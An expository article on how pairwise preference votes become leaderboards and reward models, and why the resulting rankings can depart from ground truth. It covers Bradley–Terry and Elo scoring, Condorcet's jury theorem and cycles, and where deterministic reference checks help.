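# Why Pairwise Preference Rankings Depart from Ground Truth, and How Deterministic Reference Checks Correct Them

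## Pairwise comparisons, scores and ground truth

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two items is better. Psychologists and sports statisticians have long turned such judgements into rankings, and developers of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) now do the same on a large scale. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Many such picks together produce a ranking of models, or a numerical reward for training a new model. For some prompts, though, one answer is right and the other wrong regardless of which one people pick, so a ranking built from their picks can depart from the truth. A program that compares each answer with a fixed reference, such as an answer key, can detect these errors and sometimes correct them.

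### Why evaluators ask which answer is better

An alternative to pairwise comparison is to score each answer out of five, but people use scores differently. One reader's 3 may be another's 4, so an average score reflects the scorers' habits as well as the quality of the answers. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a public website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. They chose comparisons because they saw no practical way to hold so many strangers to one grading rubric.

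There is decent evidence that experts agree more when they compare items in pairs than when they score them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings twice, once with marks from 1 to 5 and once in pairs. On Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 (identical rankings), the experts reached 0.795 with pairs and 0.697 with marks. Agreement was still higher with pairs when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. Higher agreement doesn't show that the rankings are correct, however, because experts can agree on a mistake.

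Pairwise comparisons also leave out how good each answer is. The winner of a pair may still be bad, which is why Chatbot Arena has a "both are bad" button beside the one for ties. Some evaluators collect both scores and preferences. In the evaluation that *Command A* (2025) describes, raters score each answer from 1 to 5 before they state a preference. The evaluators then compute a win rate in which a tie counts as half a win, so 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses give a win rate of 60%.

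Single votes are also too noisy to be strong evidence on their own. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, which is a small sample. Ignoring ties, people would repeat their choices at that rate if they picked their usual favourite 80% of the time and the other answer 20% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

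### From one vote to a leaderboard

Suppose a user asks two models to calculate 17 × 24. Model A replies only "408", which is correct. Model B shows neat working but makes a mistake in one step and gets 398. The user likes the working and votes for B.

On a leaderboard, that vote is a win for model B over model A. The usual way to turn wins into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Each item i has one score s_i, and

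P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(s_j − s_i)).

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The difference between the two scores equals the log-odds of winning, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing.

The analyst estimates the scores by finding the values that make the observed votes most probable. With only two models, if B wins 75 of 100 votes, its estimated score is ln(75/25), or about 1.10, higher than the other model's. With many models, the fit also uses indirect evidence, so two models that were never compared directly can still be scored from their results against a third. Predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so no particular score marks the point where answers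 start to be correct.

The Elo rating, which comes from chess, reaches similar scores one vote at a time. It uses the same curve in other units:

E_A = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), and after the vote R_A becomes R_A + K(S_A − E_A).

Here E_A is the expected result for A, S_A is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and K sets the size of the step. If A is rated 1200, B is rated 1000 and K is 32, A's expected result is 0.76. When the user votes for B, A loses 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and B gains the same amount. A win would have raised A's rating by only about 8 points, because the actual result would have been closer to the expected one.

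Elo ratings depend on the order in which votes arrive. Chiang and colleagues replaced them with a Bradley–Terry fit, which they judged better for statistical estimation, though many leaderboards still use Elo-like units. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech synthesisers for Indian languages, fits Bradley–Terry scores and reports them on an Elo-like scale, where a 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 191 points. It ranks one system above another only if the first system's whole 95% confidence interval lies above the other's. This rule is a sensible guard against having too few votes, but it doesn't protect against voters who are wrong, because the interval measures how much the scores would change with a new batch of similar votes.

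### From the same vote to a reward model

The vote on 17 × 24 can also go into a training set for a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score r. Here the competitors are the two answers themselves. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with ranking models. In the Chatbot Arena data it cites, 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. An answer in a training set is typically compared only once, with one other answer. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each answer, so the network has to learn which features of answers go with winning and apply them to answers that no one has compared.

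The training objective is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it as the likelihood of the observed choices. For one vote, with r_w the score of the winning answer and r_l that of the losing answer, the loss is

L = −ln[1/(1 + exp(r_l − r_w))].

Suppose the network starts with a score of 1.2 for "408" and 0.2 for the answer that ends in 398. The voter chose 398, so r_w is 0.2, r_l is 1.2, and the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the score of 398 and reducing that of 408. If the two scores swap, the loss drops to 0.31. The reward model now ranks the wrong product higher, but it counts as improved because the loss is the only measure in use.

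Developers then use the reward model to train an LLM. The LLM writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used this way doesn't need to predict the voters' percentages well, as long as it puts answers in the right order.

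One careless vote among thousands barely affects a ranking, but many votes that err in the same direction distort it. We can only tell that a vote is wrong by checking it against a standard that doesn't depend on the votes.

### What counts as ground truth

Ground truth is what is correct regardless of how anyone votes. For a calculation, it is the arithmetic result, so 17 × 24 is 408 even if every voter prefers 398. For a program, it is how the program behaves. A sorting function either returns every list in order or it doesn't, but a tester can try only some lists. For a factual claim, such as the year two states signed a treaty, it is what happened, though records can be incomplete or mistaken.

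A reader can check that a sonnet has fourteen lines, but there is no fact about its merit to look up. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) describes two old views of voting that are relevant here. On the "relativist" view, people disagree mainly because their preferences or values differ, and the purpose of a vote is to reach a fair compromise. On the "rationalist" view, they disagree because some of them misjudge the merits, and the purpose is to find the ordering most likely to be correct.

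The relativist has a strong case in matters of taste. Someone who prefers the plainer of two poems has made no error, and a ranking of poems only needs to report readers' preferences faithfully. The user is likewise the best judge of much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a tactful letter or an explanation at the right level. Votes on such things measure preference, so it would be a mistake to call them inaccurate. Chiang and colleagues add that a definitive ground truth is sometimes unattainable for complex tasks, and that benchmarks with fixed answers miss the open-ended way people use these systems. Paintings have no ground truth under the stricter definition, but researchers sometimes use the term more loosely. Zhao and colleagues use it for the pooled opinion of their experts, while noting that this defines an agreed scale rather than a universal one.

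Many requests mix the two. The user who voted for model B may have been right that its working was easier to follow, but the product was still wrong, and a single vote for "the better answer" can't be separated into those two judgements afterwards.

When a question has a right answer, a reference check can separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The check is a deterministic program, which means it always gives the same answer the same verdict, and it works by comparing each answer with a fixed reference. For 17 × 24, it could test whether the last number in each answer is 408. Model A passes and model B fails, however well B's answer is formatted. A pair with one correct and one incorrect answer is called a discriminative pair, and on such a pair the check and the vote can favor different answers. Checks also make errors. This one would reject a correct answer written as "four hundred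 and eight".

### When votes recover the truth

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority can be trusted to pick the correct one of two options without an answer key. Each voter must be right more often than not (in the simplest version, all with the same probability), and their errors must be independent, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out, the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. If each voter is instead wrong more often than right, that chance falls toward zero as voters are added.

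| Number of voters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the majority's decision in only two cases. Either the right side was behind by one vote and both new voters are right, or it was ahead by one vote and both are wrong. If each voter has probability p of being right, the odds of the first case against the second are p to 1 − p. At 60%, the new pair corrects three results for every two it spoils, so the majority becomes more accurate. At 45%, it corrects nine for every eleven it spoils, so each added pair makes the majority less accurate.

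Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, treats ranking from pairwise votes as a statistical estimation problem, in which votes are error-prone readings of a true order and the task is to find the order that makes those votes most probable. If the votes are independent and each has the same probability, above one half, of being correct, the most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes. Young credits Condorcet with this rule but corrects him by showing that an option that beats every other by a majority is not always the one most likely to be best.

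In his later paper Young works through a vote of 55 to 45 among people who are each right 60% of the time. The count is about 58 times more probable if the winner is the better option than if the loser is. For someone who started with no opinion, that makes the winner 98% likely to be better. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same 100 votes gives a lead of only 0.20, a near-even match. The two results are compatible because the fit estimates how often the winner would attract a vote, while Young's calculation estimates how likely it is to be the better option. But the 98% depends on the assumed 60%. With voters who were right only 40% of the time, the same count would be about 58 times more probable if the loser were better, and the count alone is not enough to determine which case applies.

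A voting rule can give more weight to more accurate voters. In Young's example, a central banker who has been right 90% of the time should have about 5.4 times as many votes as a colleague who has been right 60% of the time. Setting those weights requires past questions with known answers, to measure how often each banker was right.

Independence is probably the harder condition to meet. Even with secret ballots, voters who never speak to each other may have read the same misleading source or learned the same habits of judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension here, in that voters are likely to be wrong more often than right on the questions where they share a misleading cue. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time on 80% of questions, but only 30% of the time on the remaining 20%, which have a tempting wrong answer. Average accuracy is 62%, and if errors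 were independent throughout, a majority of 101 voters would be right on more than 99% of questions. But the majority is actually right on about 80%, the questions without the tempting answer, and a million voters would do no better.

### Incoherent rankings and wrong ones

More votes reduce random noise, but two faults can remain no matter how many people vote. First, a ranking can be incoherent, meaning that no single order or set of scores reproduces the votes behind it. This happens when majorities run in a circle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) or when one score per item cannot represent the pattern of wins. Second, a ranking can be coherent but wrong. If the correct answer is 408, but most voters prefer 398 to 408 and both to a clumsier wrong answer, the majorities are consistent and the top-ranked answer is still false.

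Anyone with the full table of votes can check it for incoherence without an answer key. But this check can't detect an error that is coherent across the votes. The scores still fit, and the confidence intervals shrink around the wrong order as votes come in, so finding the error takes evidence from outside the votes.

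## How majority votes form cycles

When majority preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, any ranking of the items contradicts at least one majority. Such cycles have several causes, and some occur even when no voter has made a mistake.

### Consistent voters, circular majorities

Condorcet, whose theorem shows when a majority is likely to be right, also found that majorities can contradict one another. Suppose three people rank three answers as follows.

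| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, although every voter's own ranking is consistent. Adding voters who divide in the same way doesn't remove the cycle. With 1,000 people holding each ranking, each majority is 2,000 to 1,000.

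The chance of a cycle depends on how scattered opinions are. If every voter is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three options, the chance of a cycle rises from 5.6% with three voters to about 8.8% with very many. The chance also rises with the number of options. In simulations with 25 such voters, no option beat all the others in 8.4% of elections with three options and in 47.5% of elections with ten. In preference training, an LLM can write an enormous number of different answers to one prompt, so a cycle among them would be almost certain if opinions about them were this scattered.

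Real opinions are usually similar enough to avoid cycles. Of 883 three-candidate contests reconstructed from real ranked ballots, only 0.7% contained a cycle. Cycles can't occur if everyone judges the options by how close they are to their own ideal point on the same scale. For example, if answers differ only in length and each reader prefers answers closer to their ideal length, an odd number of readers will always produce consistent majorities.

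### One judge who chooses in a circle

A single person can also produce a cycle. The psychologist Amos Tversky demonstrated this in 1969 with five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble had a prize 25 cents smaller than the one before and a chance of winning 1 in 24 higher, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Students chose between each pair 20 times over several sessions.

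Most of the students tended to choose the larger prize when comparing adjacent gambles. Between the first gamble and the last, the difference in chances was too large to ignore, and they tended to choose the better chance. They therefore tended to prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third and so on, but the last to the first. Tversky had picked eight students out of eighteen because they leaned this way in a trial session, so the experiment shows that such cycles exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

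Readers of chatbot answers could easily behave in the same way. If each explanation in a series is slightly better presented but slightly less accurate than the one before, a reader who overlooks small inaccuracies will prefer each explanation to its predecessor, but will reject the last when it appears beside the first.

A fixed rule applied to every pair can also produce a cycle. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) models a contest in which each item has several attributes and the item ahead on most of them wins. With three attributes, this rule can reproduce Condorcet's table, with attributes in place of voters. A single judge who applies it to accuracy, clarity and tone could therefore produce a cycle without changing criteria.

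### Prompts that favour different models

Leaderboards can also produce cycles by pooling votes on different kinds of prompt. Suppose a third of the prompts ask for code, a third for translations and a third for stories. From best to worst, three models rank A, B, C on code, B, C, A on translations and C, A, B on stories. Over all prompts, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) treat each task as a voter in the evaluation method they present in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*.

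Separate kinds of prompt aren't necessary if some models are more erratic than others. Makhijani and Ugander illustrate the point with a set of four dice known as Efron's dice:

- A has four 4s and two 0s.
- B has six 3s.
- C has two 6s and four 2s.
- D has three 5s and three 1s.

Die A beats die B with probability 2/3 because four of its six faces show a 4. B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A with the same probability. If each die stands for a model and each roll for the quality of its answer to a randomly chosen prompt, the four models form a cycle even though the better answer wins every comparison.

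### Noise that looks like a cycle

Some cycles arise by chance in small samples. If three models are equally good, each observed majority is a coin toss. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time.

Majority votes can still form a cycle by chance when models differ slightly in strength. Suppose three models have Bradley–Terry scores such that A beats B 52% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 54% of the time. With 101 votes on each pair, the observed majorities form a cycle about 18% of the time. With 1,001 votes, that drops to about 1.5%. Makhijani and Ugander prove that the true win rates can't form a cycle if each item has its own score and the random disturbances around the scores all follow the same distribution, because the item with the higher score then wins more than half the time. Unlike Condorcet's and Efron's cycles,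 those that arise by chance disappear as votes accumulate.

Andrew Myers, who runs a voting website, found cycles in 17% of online polls with at least 10 votes but only 1.2% of those with at least 300. Evaluators can also create cycles by correcting some wrong votes but not others.

### Counting triads and summing log-odds

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a way of counting cycles in 1940. It covers every group of three items, or triad, and needs only the number of items that each item beats. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others. If there are n items and item i beats a_i of them, the number of circular triads is therefore

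d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ a_i(a_i − 1)/2.

The first term is the number of triads, and the sum counts those in which one item beats both of the others. If four models beat 2, 2, 1 and 1 of their rivals, the sum is 2, so the other 2 of the 4 triads are circular.

A count of cycles treats a 51% majority like a 90% one, so a cycle of three narrow majorities counts as much as a cycle of three large ones. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, note that such a count doesn't necessarily grow as the data move further from a consistent order.

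Log-odds preserve the size of each majority. Since Bradley–Terry log-odds are differences between scores, each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus on the way round a loop:

(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0.

Xing (2026) also proves the converse in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. If the comparisons link all the items and the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, then one score per item reproduces the log-odds exactly.

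This condition can fail even when the majorities agree with a ranking. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 55% of the time. These majorities give the order A, B, C without a cycle. But the first two log-odds are 0.41 each, so any scores that fit them put A 0.81 ahead of C, which implies a 69% win rate. The observed log-odds for A over C are only 0.20. The sum round the loop is therefore 0.41 + 0.41 − 0.20, which is about 0.61 when calculated from the unrounded values.

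The Hodge decomposition, which Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues introduced to statistical ranking in 2011, separates the part that consists of differences between scores from the part that circulates round loops. With a single loop and the same number of votes for each pair, the circulating part is the loop's sum divided equally among its three sides, which here is 0.20 each. Subtracting it leaves win rates of 55% for A over B, 55% for B over C and 60% for A over C, which do fit one score per item.

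The cyclic share is the fraction of the total squared log-odds that comes from the circulating part. It is about 34% in this example, and would be 100% if three 60% majorities formed a cycle. When the share is high, one score per item fits the votes badly, and Xing shows that the fitted scores can then misorder items even when every majority is right.

Sampling noise almost always produces some cyclic share, so a test has to check whether the share is larger than noise alone would produce. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, develop tests that measure how far the observed results lie from the best-fitting scores. In their simulations, these tests detected cyclic structure considerably more often than the test based on Kendall and Babington Smith's count. Their main results concern graded outcomes, such as points margins in basketball, but they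 also discuss an extension to wins and losses.

All these tests need loops in the data. Some leaderboards compare each model only with one fixed baseline, so their comparisons never form a loop. One score per model will always fit their results, but only because they omit the comparisons that could contradict it.

### How common cycles are

The best test on human votes about chatbots comes from Xing, who started with 57,477 Chatbot Arena comparisons between 64 models. Xing dropped ties (31% of the total) and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. To measure the effect of noise, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores, used them to simulate the same number of votes on each pair, and repeated the simulation 2,000 times.

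The cyclic share was 4.2% in the real votes and averaged 2.5% in the simulated ones. If one score per model fully explained the votes, a share as high as 4.2% would be rare (p = 0.008). The result held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair, but weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). It disappeared when ties counted and the analysis also included pairs with few votes. No individual loop stood out, given how many there were. The votes pool many people and prompts, so Condorcet's mechanism or a mixture of prompts could explain the excess just as well as quirks in individual judgement could.

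The misfit is real but small. After a rough correction for noise, Xing estimates that the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. For a nearly even pair, this is equivalent to predicting a win rate about two percentage points off.

Majority cycles occur in human preference data. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examined seven datasets covering text, images, video, vision and search, and found cycles in four. In one of them, three image generators each beat the next in a cycle with win rates of only 51% or 52%, which could easily be noise. If two models were equally preferred overall, one would still get at least 52% of 1,000 votes about a fifth of the time. In each of the seven datasets, one model beat every other, so the cycles didn't affect first place.

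LLMs that act as judges produce more cycles within single prompts. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges compare three models' answers to the same instruction, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% whichever models it compared, not far below the 25% that coin tosses would give.

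Much of this came from position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. On over 96% of instructions, the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge changed its preference on at least one pair when the answers swapped places. Position bias wasn't the only cause, since GPT-4-Turbo was still inconsistent on some instructions where swapping changed none of its preferences. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of inconsistent preferences.

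These inconsistencies mostly cancelled out over many instructions. Xu and colleagues found no majority cycles between whole models when they balanced the order of answers. Rankings still depended on the baseline, because win rates can be inconsistent without forming a cycle. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. Chatbot Arena's ranking also comes from votes, so this is weak evidence of greater accuracy.

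Much higher figures, such as the 68% non-transitivity that Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *ELSPR* for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, measure something else. Yu, Liu and colleagues count every answer that belongs to a group with circular preferences, so one long loop can include most of the answers to a question. They also record a tie whenever the judge's choice changes with the order of the answers. A group can then count as non-transitive if A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C, even though there is no loop in which each answer beats the next.

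Both of Xu and colleagues' judges are old models. The closest evidence for newer ones comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). The researchers asked seven open-weight LLMs, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, to choose between items rather than judge answers. The LLMs chose which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, order and labels.

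Their test uses a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as the winner does in the more lopsided of those two pairs. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were too large to be explained by a single score per item plus random noise, and they remained when the researchers held wording and order fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than single scores did, as if the model picked one of Condorcet's voters at random for each choice. Results varied widely between models. Gemma 4 needed one ranking for city populations and about three for jokes, while the older DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about three even for city populations.

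### How much of the error cycles explain

City populations have a true order, so any cycle in answers about them must contain at least one error. The same reasoning applies to models that answer questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose models A, B and C attempt the same 100 questions and get 70, 60 and 50 right. For each pair of answers, voters pick the correct one when exactly one is correct and declare a tie otherwise. A's wins minus its losses against B equal 70 − 60 = 10, whichever questions each model missed, because questions that both got right cancel out. B likewise beats C by 10, and A beats C by 20. These margins match the differences in accuracy, so the majorities can't form a cycle. If a cycle appears on such questions, something other than correctness has affected the votes.

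Errors that form cycles are probably a small part of the total, though. The clearest reason is that a bias can fit one score per item perfectly. Suppose voters favour long answers, and each model i gains a bonus b_i in log-odds from its typical length. The bonuses cancel round a loop just as the scores do:

(b_A − b_B) + (b_B − b_C) + (b_C − b_A) = 0.

Xing notes that when voters systematically prefer familiar formats or concise answers, the fitted scores absorb that bias. The bias can then reverse the order of two models without adding to the cyclic share. One score per model accounts for about 96% of the squared log-odds in the Arena votes, and that part could contain any amount of shared bias.

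Removing circular preferences from a judge's training data also seems to do little to improve its agreement with people. Yu and colleagues deleted the judgements that caused the cycles, about a fifth of the data, and trained a smaller judge on the rest. Its non-transitivity was 50.5%, compared with 64.3% after training on all the data, but its agreement with human evaluators improved by only 0.6%. Human agreement isn't the same as correctness, but if incoherence had been the main problem, reducing it this much would presumably have raised agreement more.

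### Treating cycles as real preferences

Some researchers accept cycles as genuine preferences and drop the single score. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed one such training method, Nash learning from human feedback. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts how often people would prefer the first. Because the model compares each pair directly, it can represent a cycle.

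Training then becomes a game between two players who each supply an answer, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In this game, it means a way of answering, π*, such that

P(π* beats π) ≥ 1/2 for every other way of answering π.

In practice, training compares the LLM's answers with those from a version of itself and makes the winning kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the LLM close to its starting version.

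When the preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium is a lottery over answers. Suppose people compare three answers to 17 × 24. They prefer 398 to 408 by 60 to 40, 408 to 418 by 70 to 30, and 418 to 398 by 55 to 45, so the margins are 20, 40 and 10 points. In a cycle of three, each answer's share of the lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two, so 398 gets 40/70, 418 gets 20/70 and 408 gets 10/70. No answer beats this lottery more than half the time. Against 398, for example, the lottery loses by 20 points one time in seven, wins by 10 points two times in seven and otherwise ties, so its average margin is zero.

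Lanctot and colleagues use the same idea, under the name of maximal lotteries, to rank systems rather than to train them. It fixes some defects of a single score. When three items form an evenly balanced cycle, Elo gives them the same rating and predicts an even match for every pair, although each pair has a clear favourite. Elo ratings can also shift when someone enters near-copies of an existing model, a problem that maximal lotteries avoid. If one item beats every other, the lottery always picks it. Gharat and colleagues found such a winner in all seven of their datasets, so a lottery over whole models would have picked that winner each time. Lotteries are more likely to matter among answers to a single prompt, where cycles are more common.

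For questions of taste, a lottery is a reasonable compromise between groups who want different things. But it doesn't correct mistakes about which answer is right, because it takes the votes as given. In the example, the right product is 408, and the lottery returns it one time in seven. If most people preferred 398 to both of the other answers, there would be no cycle, and the lottery would return 398 every time. In the cycle, only the majority for 398 over 408 prefers a wrong answer to the right one. Reversing that majority would make the lottery always return 408, but we can't tell from the votes alone which majority to reverse.

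## How one score per item can put items in the wrong order

A Bradley–Terry fit gives every item a score even when no set of scores can reproduce the votes. The scores are then the closest consistent approximation, and they can rank an item second even though a majority of voters prefer it to each of the others. The order can also change with the pairs chosen for comparison, the other items included and the mix of voters.

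### A majority winner in second place

Xing constructs an example with three items. With 100 votes on each pair and rounded percentages, it looks like this:

| Pair | Share of votes | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The majorities give the order A, B, C, with no cycle. But the log-odds around the loop sum to about 2 instead of zero, so no scores can match all three results. The best-fitting scores are 0.99 for A, 1.10 for B and 0 for C. These put B first, with a predicted 53% chance of beating A, although B lost to A by 60 votes to 40.

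The reason lies in the condition that the best-fitting scores have to meet. If w_ij is the number of times i beat j, and n_ij is the number of times voters compared the two, then for every item i

Σ_j w_ij = Σ_j n_ij/(1 + exp(s_j − s_i)).

The left side is item i's actual number of wins, and the right side is the number that the scores predict. The fit therefore gets each item's total right but can be wrong about its results against particular other items. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, a higher score always means a higher predicted total, so the fitted order is the order of total wins. A has 60 + 60 = 120 wins, B has 40 + 88 = 128 and C has 40 + 12 = 52. B ranks above A, despite losing to it, because B beat C by a much larger margin than A did.

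Voting theorists call this way of ranking the Borda count, which orders candidates by how often, on average, voters prefer them to the others. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leaderboard Hacking* that Bradley–Terry leaderboards share its known weaknesses.

The fit puts A and B in the wrong order in Xing's example, which assumes true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. If the items were poems, someone could reasonably prefer a ranking that puts B first for pleasing 88 of 100 readers in one of its contests. The rule that Young credits to Condorcet would order Xing's items correctly, because the order A, B, C agrees with 208 of the 300 votes and the order B, A, C with only 188.

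### Close differences and hidden ones

Xing's proposed explanation for such votes is that people pay more attention to some differences than to others. Checking an answer takes effort, and readers with limited time rely on whatever is easy to see. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a vote for i over j are

ℓ_ij = η_ij + β_ij(R_i − R_j).

R is the value a reader would give an answer after thinking it through. The multiplier β measures how much attention the reader gives to the differences between two answers, and η is any influence unrelated to their value, such as the order in which they appear. If η is zero and β is the same for every pair, the fitted scores are a rescaled version of the true values and the ranking is correct. The reversal requires β to vary between pairs. If η is zero and β is 0.4 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 2 for B and C, true values of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C produce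 the votes in the table.

Suppose B and C solve a problem by the same steps, but C makes a mistake in one line. Readers who compare B and C can easily spot the mistake. A uses a different and better method, but readers would have to check it from the beginning, so many never see how good it is.

A near-even vote can therefore mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better but few readers can tell. The votes can't distinguish these cases because they depend only on the product of attention and difference. A result of 60 to 40 fits a difference of 0.2 with β at 2 just as well as a difference of 2 with β at 0.2. More votes give a more precise estimate of the product, but not of either factor. Xing proves that if η is also unknown, any true values are compatible with the votes, including values that put C on top.

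This matters for reward models because the differences that readers miss may be the important ones. If readers choose a fluent but subtly misleading answer over an accurate one nearly half the time, the reward model learns to score the two almost equally. A larger network trained on the same votes would have the same problem. Even finding out which of two answers is better takes more votes when readers pay less attention. In Xing's model, halving the attention roughly quadruples the minimum number needed.

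Separating the two cases takes another kind of measurement. Xing looks at response times in an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true differences were known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about how large it was. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

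The experiment also supports the idea that attention or skill varies, since the same difference in angle moved some participants' log-odds six times as much as others'. It is weaker evidence about chatbot answers, because readers who overlook a false claim may vote quickly and confidently, and their response times then wouldn't reveal the difference they missed.

The three-item example is also more extreme than the available data on whole models. The misfit in the Arena votes was small, and uneven attention is only one possible cause of it. The misfit is therefore unlikely to put a model below one that it beats 60 to 40, but it could easily reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

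### How matchmaking changes the order

The fit also depends on how often voters compare each pair, even when their preferences stay the same. Suppose the win rates in Xing's example are fixed and the number of comparisons between A and B varies. With 100 comparisons, B leads A by 0.12. With 140 they tie, and with 200 A leads by 0.10. If nobody compares A with B, B leads by 1.59, because the only evidence about the two is that B beat C by more than A did. If instead nobody compares B with C, A leads B by 0.41 and B ties with C.

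Xing shows that when votes are split nearly evenly, the fit is approximately the consistent part of the Hodge decomposition, with each pair weighted by its share of the comparisons. On a real leaderboard, these weights are very uneven. In the Arena data, only 15% of the possible pairs among the models in Xing's test had enough votes to be included.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arena corrects for this. Each vote counts in inverse proportion to the chance that the website would show that pair. If one pair appears twice as often as another, each of its votes counts half as much. This stops the schedule from affecting the order, as long as every pair gets some votes. The three-item reversal would still occur, because the correction gives every pair equal weight whatever the schedule, and B comes first when the weights are equal.

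Different rating methods also respond differently to uneven matchmaking. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) applied several methods to the same votes in each of two datasets. One of the methods was Glicko, an extension of Elo that tracks how reliable each rating is. In the Chatbot Arena data, 57 models had between 954 and 30,416 comparisons each. In SLAM, a controlled evaluation, 11 models had between 501 and 529 each. The table gives the rank correlation between the resulting orders, where 1 means they are identical.

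| Methods | Chatbot Arena | SLAM |
|---|---|---|
| Elo and Bradley–Terry | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Elo and Glicko | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Bradley–Terry and Glicko | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Balanced matchmaking seems to help. It helps Bradley–Terry because, with equal numbers of comparisons, it ranks items by total wins. Bradley–Terry's correlation with the plain win rate was 0.98 on SLAM and 0.91 on Arena. SLAM also has far fewer models, though, so balance may not explain the whole improvement.

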